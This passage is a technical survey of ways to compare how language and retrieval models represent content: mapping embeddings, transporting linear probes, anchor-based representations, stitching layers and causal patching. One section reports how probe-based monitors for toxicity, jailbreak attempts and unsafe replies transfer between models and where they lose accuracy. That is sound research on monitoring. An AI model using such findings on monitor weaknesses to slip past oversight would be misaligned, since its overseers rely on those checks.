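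A failed vec2vec run is weak evidence that two models represent content differently. Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. For GTE and GTR, leaving out either the dot-product requirement or the round trip through the other model reduced success from 91% to zero. With 10,000 passages from GTE, the right text ranked first only 1% of the time, compared with 81% for 50,000. If both models can be run, fitting a map on paired texts is a better first test because it needs less data and a failure is easier to interpret.

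## Transporting probes: does a property read from one model read from the other?

A map's reconstruction score describes the whole embedding, so it doesn't show whether a particular property, such as a text's date or subject, has a corresponding direction in both models. The usual way to look for a property is to train a probe on each model. If both probes work, both models contain the property, but the probes' directions may be unrelated, because training picks whichever direction works in that model. In probe transport, a researcher trains a probe on model A only, converts it with a map between the two models, and tests it on model B without further training, so training can't pick a new direction for model B.

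### What separate probes can show

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *MultiContrievers*, trained separate probes on 25 retrieval models. All 25 came from the same recipe, but each started from a different version of the language model BERT and saw the training data in a different order. The probes read a person's gender and occupation from the vector of a biography. The researchers measured how easily they could do so by

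$$\text{compression} = \frac{n\log_2 k}{L},$$

where $n$ is the number of biographies and $k$ the number of possible labels. The numerator is the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels without the vectors. $L$ is the number of bits it takes if a probe predicts each new batch of labels after training on the earlier ones. A compression of 1 means that the vectors don't help, and a probe that learns from few examples gives a high value.

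Compression was about 37 for gender and 7.5 for occupation, with little variation between runs. Both properties were easier to read from the retrieval models than from the original BERT models. Scores on individual datasets varied much more, although the runs reached the same training accuracy and usually had about the same average on BEIR. On Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, nDCG@10 ranged from roughly 19 to 26 points. The run that scored highest on Natural Questions had the lowest score of any run on a set of financial questions.

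How easily a probe could read gender or occupation was mostly unrelated to the score on most datasets. But it did matter for queries that specify a gender, such as one asking for Finland's first female prime minister. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed gender from the query and document vectors by repeatedly training a gender classifier and projecting out the direction it used. Compression fell to 1.4 and the score on the gendered queries fell by 5 points, while the score on other queries about people and things stayed the same. The score on a benchmark with few gendered queries would therefore depend very little on whether a model encodes gender.

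Each run had its own probes, so the results don't show whether the 25 models encode gender in corresponding directions. Transporting one run's probe to the other 24 models would be a good way to find out.

### Converting a probe

Let $a$ and $b$ be the column vectors of the same text in models A and B, and let the fitted map from B to A be $a \approx Mb + c$. A probe on A computes $w\cdot a + k$ and predicts yes if the result is positive. Substituting the map gives

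$$w\cdot(Mb + c) + k = (M^\top w)\cdot b + (w\cdot c + k).$$

The probe's weights on B are therefore $M^\top w$, and its constant is $w\cdot c + k$. Mapping vectors from B to A moves the probe in the opposite direction, from A to B. If A has 1,024 dimensions and B has 3,072, $M$ has 1,024 rows and 3,072 columns, so $M^\top w$ has 3,072 numbers, one for each of B's dimensions.

Take two dimensions, no constants, and

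$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad w = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -1\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^\top w = \begin{pmatrix} 2\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

A text at (1, 3) in B is at (5, 3) in A. The original probe gives it $5 - 3 = 2$, and the converted probe gives it $2\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 3 = 2$. A common mistake is to convert $w$ with the inverse of $M$, as if it were the vector of a text. That leaves the weights at (1, −1), so the text scores $1 - 3 = -2$ and the prediction changes from yes to no.

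In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use the same rule and contrast it with the rule for steering vectors. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's internal state to change its output. It is a displacement, like the difference between two texts' vectors, so the map from A to B applies to it directly. For a rotation, the two rules give the same result because the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

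If $M$ comes from least squares or ridge regression, each of its rows predicts one coordinate of $a$ from $b$. Their combination $M^\top w$ is then exactly the regression that predicts A's probe score from B's vector. Transporting the probe is therefore equivalent to scoring the map's training texts with A's probe and fitting a regression from B's vectors to those scores.

This is why the map needs texts without the probe's labels. On the probe's labelled texts, A's scores almost match the labels, so fitting the map there would be nearly the same as training a new probe on B. Deleting the labels doesn't solve this, because A's scores still separate the two classes. General text unrelated to the probe's dataset is safer.

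A probe that works after a rotation is stronger evidence of shared structure than one that works after an unrestricted map. The rotation has to convert all probes with one rigid turn, while an unrestricted map can send each probe to a separate direction in B.

### Ceiling, floor and ratio

The test needs four results on the same held-out texts:

- a probe trained on B with labels (the ceiling);
- the transported probe;
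- the same probe sent through a map fitted on shuffled pairs of texts (the floor);
- a classifier that sees only the words of each text and uses neither model.

A convenient measure is AUROC, the probability that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Suppose the ceiling is 0.92, the transported probe reaches 0.88 and the floor is 0.52. Then

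$$\frac{0.88 - 0.52}{0.92 - 0.52} = \frac{0.36}{0.40} = 0.90,$$

so the transported probe keeps 90% of what B's own probe gains over the floor.

How much this result means depends on the word classifier's score. If it reaches 0.87, the property can be predicted from vocabulary, and the result may show only that both models encode the same words. If it reaches 0.60, the two models share information that word counts don't capture.

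The floor should be an average over many shuffles, because a single shuffled map can score well above or below 0.5 by chance. The ratio is unreliable when the ceiling is low. With a ceiling of 0.56 and a floor of 0.52, an error of 0.02 in the transported probe's AUROC changes the ratio by 0.5. Resampling the test texts gives a confidence interval for the ratio.

AUROC also understates losses near its maximum. One can convert it to $d' = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function and $d'$ is the gap between the two groups' mean scores in standard deviations. The AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 become 1.99 and 1.66, and the transported probe keeps 84% instead of 90%. AUROC does not depend on the probe's constant, so a probe can rank the texts well on B and still put the boundary between yes and no in the wrong place. Accuracy at the converted boundary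 is therefore worth reporting too.

### The part of a model that probes can see

A probe depends on only one direction. Suppose A's vectors record a text's date, tone and length, while B's record its date, subject and language. A date probe would transfer perfectly, even though the models share nothing else.

Lee and Kondor make this precise for a set of probes. Stack the weights of $k$ probes as the rows of a matrix $W$. If $Wv = 0$, moving a text along $v$ changes no probe's score, so the probes can't see that direction. The *probe-visible quotient* is what remains when vectors that differ only along invisible directions count as the same. In the example, it is a single number, the date. Lee and Kondor prove that if probes on two models can produce the same set of scores on all texts, an invertible linear map connects the two quotients, even if the models differ in width. (The theorem excludes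 redundant probes, meaning combinations of probes that score zero on every text.)

The theorem holds because the probes' scores can serve as coordinates for the quotient, so two models with the same scores have the same coordinates. It is useful mainly for showing how little a successful transport implies. Eleven probes cover at most 11 of the 4,096 dimensions of a model such as Mistral-7B. In the version for nearly equal scores, the probes should also be diverse, because two probes with almost the same weights cover little more than one does, and small errors in the difference between their scores become large errors in the quotient.

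In their main transfer test, Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen2.5-7B, including five for the properties below. They then converted the probes for use on other language models, using unlabeled texts that both Qwen and the target model had encoded. One target was a network with random weights.

| AUROC | Qwen2.5-7B, own probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Mistral-7B | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
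| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Jailbreak attempts | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.669 | 0.522 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Content that needs moderation | 0.890 | 0.836 | 0.820 | 0.512 |

The transfer to Mistral is the most informative because another company developed that model. Four of the five probes work well on Mistral. For toxicity and sentiment, the converted probes did at least as well as probes trained on 500 labelled examples from the target model. The random network is a partial text-only control because its vectors still depend on which words a text contains. Its score of 0.632 on harmful content means some of the 0.773 on Mistral requires no learned structure.

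The quotient can also hide structure that two models share. Lee and Kondor simulated two models that share eight dimensions and trained five probes on one model. They then tested a property that both models shared by construction but that lay outside the probes' span. Transfer through the quotient scored at chance, while a map of the full vectors reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.99. Similarly, with real models, a probe for privacy violations that was not among the eight probes defining the quotient reached 0.677 on Mistral through the quotient and 0.929 through the full map.

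Lee and Kondor regard such success through the full map as risky, since nothing in the set of probes supports it. That concern is reasonable for someone deploying a safety monitor. For comparing two models, though, the 0.929 is evidence that they share a further direction, and the 0.677 mainly reflects the choice of probes.

### Transfers through maps fitted on general text

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues tested transport within one family of models. They used general web text to fit affine maps in both directions between the middle layers of a smaller and a larger model, and also trained the two maps to undo each other. Over eight yes-or-no classification datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70m and applied to vectors converted from Pythia-160m reached an average accuracy close to that of a probe trained on Pythia-160m.

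They also tried probes that use only 1 to 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. These usually did better than probes on random features, but transferred poorly on datasets about code and language. Retraining the probes' weights on the same transferred features largely restored the accuracy, so the information had survived the conversion but the old weights no longer fit it.

The map's training text may be part of the reason. In a related experiment, transferred steering vectors that make Gemma 2 answer in another language worked better for languages more common in the web text. The larger model answered in German 83% of the time with the transferred vector and 85% with its own. For Bulgarian, the rate fell from 24% with its own vector to zero with the transferred one.

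Sadeghi and Becker used models from three companies: LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 Wikipedia texts, not on the probes' datasets. One probe separated true from false answers to questions about common misconceptions, and the other positive from negative reviews of restaurants and businesses. Testing both properties on all six ordered pairs of models gives 12 transfers.

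| Share of the target model's own result | True or false answers, and sentiment | "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, AUROC above 0.5 | 81–91% | 89–96% |
| Probe, in $d'$ | 65–79% | 82–92% |
| Steering vector, effect on output | 44–93% | 30–79% |

The last column is for a separate property, whether the model fails to answer a factual question correctly in any of six attempts. This depends on each model's behaviour, so the same question can have different labels for different models.

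The transported probes did well even though the maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variance on the texts used to test the probes, compared with 48% to 70% on Wikipedia text. This is expected from the quotient, since a map that is wrong in most directions can still be right along the one a probe uses. The transport test is therefore still worth running when the reconstruction score is low.

The ratios use 0.5 as the floor instead of a shuffled map. A word classifier would probably also do well on the reviews, because words such as "terrible" reveal the label. The result for true and false answers is harder to explain by vocabulary alone. The 12 transfers aren't independent, because they involve only three models.

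Steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 transfers, but in only 9 when the probes' results are measured in $d'$. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance. The models may be more alike in how a property can be read than in how it can be changed, but part of the loss could come from the maps.

### Anchors instead of a map

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid the map altogether. They describe each text by its angles to a fixed set of anchor texts:

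$$r_j(x) = \arccos\frac{h(x)\cdot h(t_j)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(t_j)\|},$$

where $h$ is the model's vector and $t_j$ is anchor number $j$. With 300 anchors, every text has 300 numbers in any model, and the seventeenth always refers to the same anchor. A probe trained on these numbers can run on another model unchanged. Because stretching changes angles, success here requires closer agreement than success through an affine map does, at least in the angles on which the probe depends.

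Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, so a probe on the raw vectors can run on either model. That makes them a good test of whether matching dimensions are enough for a probe to transfer. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three datasets, in versions with two and four options. One type of probe predicted which option the model would choose, and another predicted which option was correct.

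| Mean AUROC (%) over both directions | Raw vectors | Angles to anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Option the model will choose | 51.7 | 99.3 |
| Correct option | 44.4 | 88.7 |
| All | 48.0 | 94.0 |

The rise from 48.0 to 94.0 shows that the two models have different axes but similar angles. The average somewhat overstates how well the method works, because half of it comes from predicting which option the model is about to output. The lowest result with anchors was 62.9, for the correct answers to two-option questions from TruthfulQA. The raw probes also varied more than their average suggests. One scored 19.6, far below chance, so it separated the answers fairly well but with the sign reversed. The raw probes used one layer and the anchored probes used all layers, but the difference in axes probably explains more of the rise, because anchored probes that used a single layer did about as well in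 other tests.

In larger groups of models, the source model was chosen by how well its probes transferred to other known models. The anchored probes kept about 91% of the above-chance AUROC for correct answers, 85% for unsafe replies and 88% for whether a mathematical solution would turn out correct. The losses look larger at a strict threshold. For unsafe replies to prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, AUROC fell from 94.9 to 86.4. With the threshold set to flag 10% of safe replies, the probe caught 63.5% of unsafe replies, down from 82.0%.

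### Ruling out vocabulary

*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) includes useful controls, although it maps emotion vectors rather than trained probes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 205,200 short stories about 171 emotions, and six versions of Gemma 2 encoded them. An emotion's vector is the average encoding of its stories minus the average encoding of all stories, after some cleaning. Hollowell used four fifths of the emotions to fit a rotation with one overall scale from one model's vectors to another's, then checked whether each remaining emotion landed closest to its own vector in the other model.

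| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Held-out emotions, 15 pairs of models | correct in 2,564 of 2,565 cases |
| Emotions shuffled and map refitted 10,000 times, for one pair | no shuffle matched the real score |
| Different story topics for the two models | all 32 fits met the preset criterion |
| Vectors from the models' token tables, before any layer runs | correct in every case |
| Word counts, with different topics and no map | correct in about 88% of cases |

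The first three checks would normally be convincing evidence that the models share a learned arrangement of emotions, but the last two weaken it. A token table gives each word or word fragment a fixed starting vector, so the average of these vectors over a story reflects little more than which words occur. Word counts did about as well as the maps when the story topics differed, even with the names of the emotions excluded. The correspondence between the models is real, but stories about guilt and joy use different words, and any model sensitive to those words could place the emotions in similar positions.

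The same could happen with retrieval models, which also learn a lot from vocabulary. A probe is more useful if it tests a property that word counts can't recover, such as whether a text supports or disputes a claim when both kinds of text use the same terms.

### What exists for retrieval models

Most published transport results come from models that generate text. One direct result for embedding models comes from Chan and colleagues, who moved a news-topic probe between two models with a common ancestor without using a map. Bakker and Louizos credit the idea of anchors to Moschella and co-authors, who used them in 2023 to transfer classifiers between encoders.

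The mapped queries from the previous section were also transported probes, because a query vector acts as a linear probe on the document vectors, and rotating it lets it search another model's index. The models e5-base and bge-base tie on recall, but the rotation between them lost part of that recall. Retrieval is a harder test than most of those above, because a query has to pick out a few documents among a million, while a sentiment probe only divides texts into two groups. A tied pair could therefore share many broad properties and still lose much of its recall when one model's queries search the other's index.

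Results from language models may not fully carry over to retrieval models. Probes of language models usually read internal layers, whereas comparisons of retrieval models use the final embedding, which contrastive training has reshaped. In the 25 retrievers, that training made gender and occupation easier to read, so transporting probes between final embeddings looks feasible.

### Why a transported probe fails

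If a probe reads a property of the text, a failure is easier to trace because both models can encode the same labelled test texts. The researcher can then compare the labels with the original probe's scores on A and the transported probe's scores on B. If the scores on A don't separate the labels, the problem lies with the probe. If the scores on A separate the labels but the scores on B don't, the probe works on these texts, and either the map is poor or the models differ.

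A probe may perform poorly because it is badly constructed. When Sadeghi and Becker used the difference between the two classes' mean vectors as a probe, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.89. Adjusting this direction for variation among texts within each class raised the AUROC to between 0.96 and 0.98 on the same vectors. Transporting the unadjusted probe could have made the models look more different than they are.

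A probe can also detect something other than the property it is meant to detect. In the experiments by Bakker and Louizos, probes transferred from other models to identify correct answers to TruthfulQA questions failed on Llama-3.2-3B, with an average AUROC of 46.4, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of the questions correctly, the lowest share of the six models. A more accurate model usually chooses the correct option, so a probe trained on it may learn to detect which option the model chose. That probe would then fail on a model that often chooses wrongly. This would explain why transfer tracked the target model's accuracy so closely (a rank correlation of 0.98 over 36 combinations of model and dataset).

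But a probe can score low on A even when its direction is right. A probe trained on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 68.2 on that model but 94.8 on the 70-billion-parameter model, close to the 96.0 of the larger model's own probe. The small model's vectors may be noisy along a direction that the large model encodes clearly. The large model's probe scored at chance (50.5) on the small model, so testing only that transfer would have suggested that the models share nothing relevant.

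To check the map, one can fit it on increasing amounts of general text. If the transported probe keeps improving, the map is still limiting its performance. Lee and Kondor found that more unlabelled text did improve their transfers. One can also send several other probes through the same map. If they all fail, the map is probably at fault. Refitting the map on texts like the probe's own is risky, because an unrestricted map could then find whatever direction B uses for the property, even one that doesn't correspond to A's. A rotation is safer for this check because it can't adapt to a single probe.

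The case for a real difference is strongest when A's probe works on the test texts, a probe trained on B works too, other probes transfer well, and more mapping text doesn't help. The closest published example is GPT-OSS-20B in Bakker and Louizos's study. Transferred probes that predict whether a mathematical solution will be correct reached 52.4 on this model, while probes trained on the model itself reached about 78.5. Probes for correct answers to general-knowledge questions transferred to it with an average of 94.4, so its vectors can be compared with those of other models for at least some properties. But the two tasks used different anchor texts, so poor anchors for mathematics could also explain the low score. GPT-OSS-20B also sends each token through only some of its parts, called experts, and Bakker and Louizos couldn't separate the effect of this design from other differences.

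If a probe trained on B also fails, the transported probe may have failed because B lacks the property or encodes it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. A small nonlinear probe on B can help tell these cases apart, provided it also beats the word classifier.

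## Swapping parts and intervening: do the models use the same structure?

A probe doesn't show that a model uses a property to rank documents, even if the same probe works on two models. Suppose both models record a document's date in one coordinate, and every query vector has a zero there. The date then adds nothing to any score, but a probe can still recover it, a linear map can still convert it from one model's representation to the other's, and CKA still counts it as agreement.

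To find out what a model uses, researchers change something inside it and observe the output. In stitching, they connect the early layers of one model to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. In a causal intervention, they replace one internal state with the state from another input and check whether the output changes as it would if the proposed mechanism were correct.

### Joining two halves

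Let $f_{\le i}$ be the first $i$ layers of model A and $g_{>j}$ the layers of model B after layer $j$. The stitched model is

$$h(x) = g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big),$$

where $T$ is usually an affine map that converts each token's vector separately. Both halves stay frozen, so training changes only $T$. The usual score is the stitched model's accuracy divided by B's own. *NinaXander* (2026) credits the method to Lenc and Vedaldi, who used it on image networks, as did the main studies that followed.

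There are two common ways to train $T$. Task-loss matching trains $T$ so that the stitched model gives the right answers. Direct matching fits $T$ without using the answers, so that the converted vectors resemble those B computes itself. This is similar to fitting the linear maps between embeddings, but at a hidden layer.

Stitching two retrieval models makes sense only before the last layer, since a stitch at the final embedding is just a fitted linear map. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (Insulla, Huang and Rosasco, 2025) proves something similar for classifiers. If only a linear layer of model B follows the stitch, the stitched model's error is that of a linear model trained on model A's vectors, so B hardly matters. If B's later layers are nonlinear but their output never changes abruptly when their input changes slightly, high kernel alignment (CKA without the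 centring) limits how much error stitching can add. The bound holds in only one direction, so a successful stitch doesn't imply high alignment.

### Stitches that work for the wrong reason

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, found that stitching can succeed between layers that don't correspond. They trained 16 small image classifiers to more than 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and used the task loss to stitch every block of each network into every block of every network. Each block worked with all blocks at an earlier relative depth in the receiving network, although they had expected it to work only with its counterpart and perhaps a few neighbours. Stitches that involved an untrained network mostly failed, so $T$ was not powerful enough to solve the task by itself.

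One explanation is that late layers still contain the information the receiver uses, which for a classifier may be little more than the class. The other is that the stitch produces vectors unlike the receiver's usual inputs that still lead to the right label. Hernandez and colleagues favoured this "hacking" hypothesis and tested it by comparing the stitched vectors with the ones the receiver would normally get. The differences were mostly in the predicted direction but too small to decide between the two explanations.

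Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found stronger evidence for hacking. For each layer, they trained a detector to distinguish the receiver's normal vectors from unusual ones. In most cases, it could tell the vectors produced by task-trained stitches from normal ones almost perfectly, although the stitched networks were usually accurate. This was true even of some stitches that joined a layer to itself. Those stitches started as the identity map, which changes nothing, but training on the task moved them away from it.

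They also tested whether each method rates a layer as most similar to itself, and to the layer at the same depth when comparing two training runs. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time for ResNet-18, which has eight blocks, and 8.3% of the time for the vision transformer, which has 12.

| Correct layer identified (%) | ResNet, same network | Transformer, same network | ResNet, two runs | Transformer, two runs |
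|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss stitching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Direct matching, by distance between vectors | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |

The first row may look worse than it is because many task-trained stitches were almost perfectly accurate, so tiny differences could decide which layer ranked first. The detector results don't have this problem. The last column matters most for retrieval, because text encoders are transformers too. No method could reliably match layers between two runs of the same transformer, so we can't assume that layer six of one encoder corresponds to layer six of another.

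Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching but still consider task-loss stitching useful as evidence of dissimilarity. If even a stitch trained for the task fails, the receiving model probably can't use the sending model's representation, at least through an affine map.

### A repair, and what it leaves open

Direct matching can mislead as well. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, trained a classifier on images in which the colour of an added pixel revealed the class. It performed barely above chance on ordinary images. Yet when they stitched it into an ordinary classifier, using images with the pixel, both kinds of matching rated the deep layers as highly similar. The stitch only has to turn one model's vector for "cat" into the other's, regardless of whether each model recognised the cat by the pixel or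 by its ears.

Their repair tests whether the two models also ignore the same features. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until A's early layers produce almost the same vectors for it as for the original. They then train the stitch on these artificial images, with B's response to them as the target, and test the stitch on normal images. If B depends on features that A ignores, B responds differently to the artificial image and the original, so the stitch learns a conversion that fails on normal images.

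With this change, agreement between the pixel-trained model and the ordinary one fell to chance, while agreement between two ordinary training runs was much higher. Athanasiadis and colleagues also made the test stricter by comparing the predicted probabilities for each image instead of overall accuracy. They acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for checking their measure, and that they studied only image classifiers. The method would need changes for text because words, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted gradually. A rough substitute would be to collect pairs of real texts that A encodes almost identically and see whether B separates them.

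A better stitching score doesn't always mean greater similarity. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the most flexible stitching layer often did worse than a simpler network. This may be because the stitched model gains from combining different information, an advantage it would lose if the stitch reproduced the receiver's own vectors perfectly.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, points out that a stitch can also pass on information that the sending model does not use. Suppose A records a document's date but never uses it, while B relies on dates. A stitch from A to B can pass on the date and work well, although the two models rank documents by different properties.

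For two tied encoders, these results suggest the following controls:

- Fit the stitch by direct matching, and check that the converted vectors fall within B's normal range.
- Stitch all pairs of layers in both directions.
- Stitch B to itself and to a second training run of B for a ceiling, and use an untrained sender for a floor.
- Compare the stitched model's results with B's query by query, including on texts where likely cues conflict.

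Stitching hidden layers together also requires both models to split a text into the same tokens, because the stitch converts vectors token by token. This is usually true of models built on the same version of BERT but not of models from different families.

### Corrupting a fact and restoring it

Causal interventions can test a specific mechanism. *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models* (Arora, Rathi et al., 2025) used them to compare seven architectures on associative recall. The models read a sequence of keys and values, then one of the keys, and have to return its value rather than search documents. After "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", for example, the answer is 3. Each input in the main experiment had 32 pairs, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols.

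A model could solve this task in several ways. In one, called induction, it stores the link between key and value at the value's position as it reads the sequence, so that the position of the 3 also records that C came before it. When C appears again, a later layer finds the position with that record and copies the value. Alternatively, the model could combine the key and value only at the final position.

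To distinguish these mechanisms, the researchers changed the original C to another symbol, which made the question unanswerable. They then restored the state between the first and second layers from the unaltered run at a single position. If restoring it at the value recovers the answer, the first layer had stored the link there. If restoring it at the final C (the query) works, the first layer had already moved the answer to the end. If restoring it at the original key works, the second layer makes the link.

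| Probability of the correct answer (%) | Unaltered | Key changed | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, width 256 | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based, width 32 | 92.0 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 91.9 | 2.7 |
| Mamba, width 256 | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet, width 256 | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

Attention is the standard transformer, and the other three are alternatives that need less compute. The best Attention model answered every test question correctly, while the best Based and Mamba models scored 99.1% and 91.3%, so Attention and Mamba are not tied. The small Based model and the large Mamba model are a better pair to compare, because their unaltered scores are less than two points apart but the interventions have opposite effects on them. 320 test inputs are too few to show that the two models are tied within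 a narrow margin, but chance can't explain a difference between 91.9 and 5.4.

Mamba also stores links as it reads, although these results suggest that it makes the link only at the last position. Arora and colleagues reached this revised conclusion by intervening inside its first layer, which begins with a short convolution that mixes each token with the few before it. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some degree, the convolution moved information about the key to the position of the next key, which is C for the pair "A 2" in the example. Mamba therefore stores the link one position later than Attention does, and within a single layer. Arora and colleagues count this as a form of induction.

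Whether two models use the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. Attention and Based look identical at the boundary between layers, although Based forms its links with a short convolution and Attention with an attention layer. Mamba looks different from both at that boundary but partly similar inside the layer.

### When the key and value are not adjacent

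A convolution can solve associative recall by position alone, because each value directly follows its key. Arora and colleagues therefore designed a harder task, Associative Treecall, in which a random grammar generates sequences with a tree structure and the model has to recall which symbol belongs to which. The distance between related symbols varies, as it does in natural language. After "John had chicken and Mary had pork", a reader can tell who ate the chicken even if other words come between the name and the food.

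Mamba did at least as well as every other architecture on this task at every width. Most mechanisms stayed the same. Restoring the state at the value mainly helped Attention and Based, while restoring it at the query or the key helped Mamba. The contrast was less sharp than before because the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others, so a model can sometimes guess the answer even after the key has changed.

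Without its short convolutions, Mamba failed completely on the first task, but on this one it still reached 93.4% at width 256, close to Based's 92.2%. Restoring the state at the value now recovered the correct answer. Mamba had learned two-layer induction in place of its usual mechanism, so neither the architecture nor the score reliably showed which mechanism a model used.

### Redirecting the second hop

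Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Token Before the Value Is the Key*, studied recall that needs two lookups. If the input links Anna to Oslo and Oslo to Norway, a question about Anna should lead to Norway. The models again recall facts from their own input, and the main comparison uses small four-layer networks. Training differed in how many lookup stages the model had and whether it also had to give the intermediate answer.

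| Training | Chains from a fixed table (%) | New chains (%) | Effect of swapping the intermediate state |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, fixed table | 100 | 49 | 0.00 |
| Final answers only, from scratch | 100 | 51 | 0.00 |
| Two stages, changing links, intermediate answers included | 100 | 98 | 19.15 |

Guessing would get 50% of the new chains right. The last column shows how much swapping the intermediate state changes the correct answer's lead over its rival, in raw score units. All three models tie exactly on the fixed table, but the swap affects only the model that can follow new chains. The other two evidently reach the familiar answers without using the intermediate state.

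Cheng and colleagues looked for the link between the two lookups using pairs of prompts in which the starting item led to different intermediate items and so to different answers. They copied the state after the first lookup from one prompt into the other, only at the position of the question. The model then gave the answer that matched the inserted state 91.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they inserted states at the positions of the stored facts instead. In the reverse direction, inserting the original state restored the original answer 99.7% of the time. This is strong evidence that the model uses the result of the first lookup to carry out the second.

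The study also shows how a model can pass a two-hop test with one lookup. When the second link never changed during training, a model memorized the second fact and so answered 98% of familiar questions without reading it. Its accuracy fell to zero when the second link changed. A hop-count ladder that uses old, well-known facts could miss the same shortcut in a retrieval model.

Models with similar scores can perform even a single lookup differently. Cheng and colleagues varied how strongly a recurrent layer retains earlier information. With weak retention, recall was 93.0% and the model depended on information stored at the value. With strong retention, recall was 97.7% and that dependence disappeared, because the model read the answer from its running memory instead. The gap in recall was about as large as the variation between training runs.

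### Intervening on document encoders

Researchers have used similar interventions on real retrieval models, but mostly on one model at a time. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) introduced the procedure, and *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers* (van Marken and Petcu, 2025) repeated it. Both papers studied how TAS-B, a six-layer document encoder, responds to repeated query words.

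The experiment starts with two versions of a document. One has an extra query word at the end, and the other has a neutral filler word in its place so that the lengths match. The researchers encode both, copy one internal state from the version with the query word into the other and compute the score again. *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models* (2025) gives the measure as

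$$\text{impact} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{perturbed}} - s_{\text{baseline}}},$$

where $s$ is the dot product with the query. If the filler version scores 80, the query-word version 90 and the patched version 88, the impact is 0.8, so the copied state accounts for most of the added word's effect.

In TAS-B, three of the 72 attention heads accounted for most of the effect, and in the last two layers the information reached the position that produces the embedding. When the word was at the start of the document instead, the same heads had a negative effect. The experiments used the 100 queries whose scores changed most, so these heads may matter less for ordinary queries.

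*MechIR* (2025) comes closest to comparing two models. In a software demonstration, it applied such interventions to an encoder of the type discussed here and to a cross-encoder, which reads the query and document together. No single attention head had a strong effect in the first. But the two designs are very different, and nobody appears to have published a study that applies matched interventions to two document encoders with equal benchmark scores.

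The pair e5-base and bge-base would be a good candidate, since they tied on recall in the index-migration study and both build on BERT. A test could have four steps:

1. Write pairs of documents that differ in one fact and have the same number of tokens, such as a novelist's birthplace, and queries about that fact. Keep the pairs for which both models' scores change clearly.
2. In each model, copy the state at one layer and one type of token from one document to the other, and record the impact. Repeat for all layers and token types.
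3. Correlate the two models' patterns of impact, and compare the result with that for two training runs of the same model.
4. Insert a state from one model into the other and check whether the score moves towards the inserted fact.

Step 4 could use Grant's method, which learns a rotation $Q$ for each model and swaps only some of the rotated coordinates:

$$h_{\text{new}} = Q_B^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big).$$

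Here $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' states, and $D$ selects the coordinates to replace. Because the rest of B's state stays in place, the swap is less able than a full stitch to pass on information that A does not use. The test should run in both directions and compare the results with those from B's own state and from an unrelated document's state. The unrelated state should not produce the same effect. The researchers should fit the rotations on different facts from the ones they test.

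The comparison has to leave out patches that copy the states of all tokens at one layer, or the final embedding, because these states determine the whole output and the impact is always 1. Head numbers don't help match heads across models, since the third head in one model has no special relation to the third head in another. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (2026) offers a better basis for comparison. It finds the heads that directly affect the relevance score and then traces which earlier heads feed them, so one could compare these whole routes across models.

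A patch that has no effect doesn't prove that the model never uses that state, because another part may take over. Cheng and colleagues disabled the first lookup stage in a model trained on one schedule, and the model could still recall because the second stage could do the same job. When they disabled the first stage in a model trained on the usual schedule, recall failed. Disabling several parts together would help reveal such backups.

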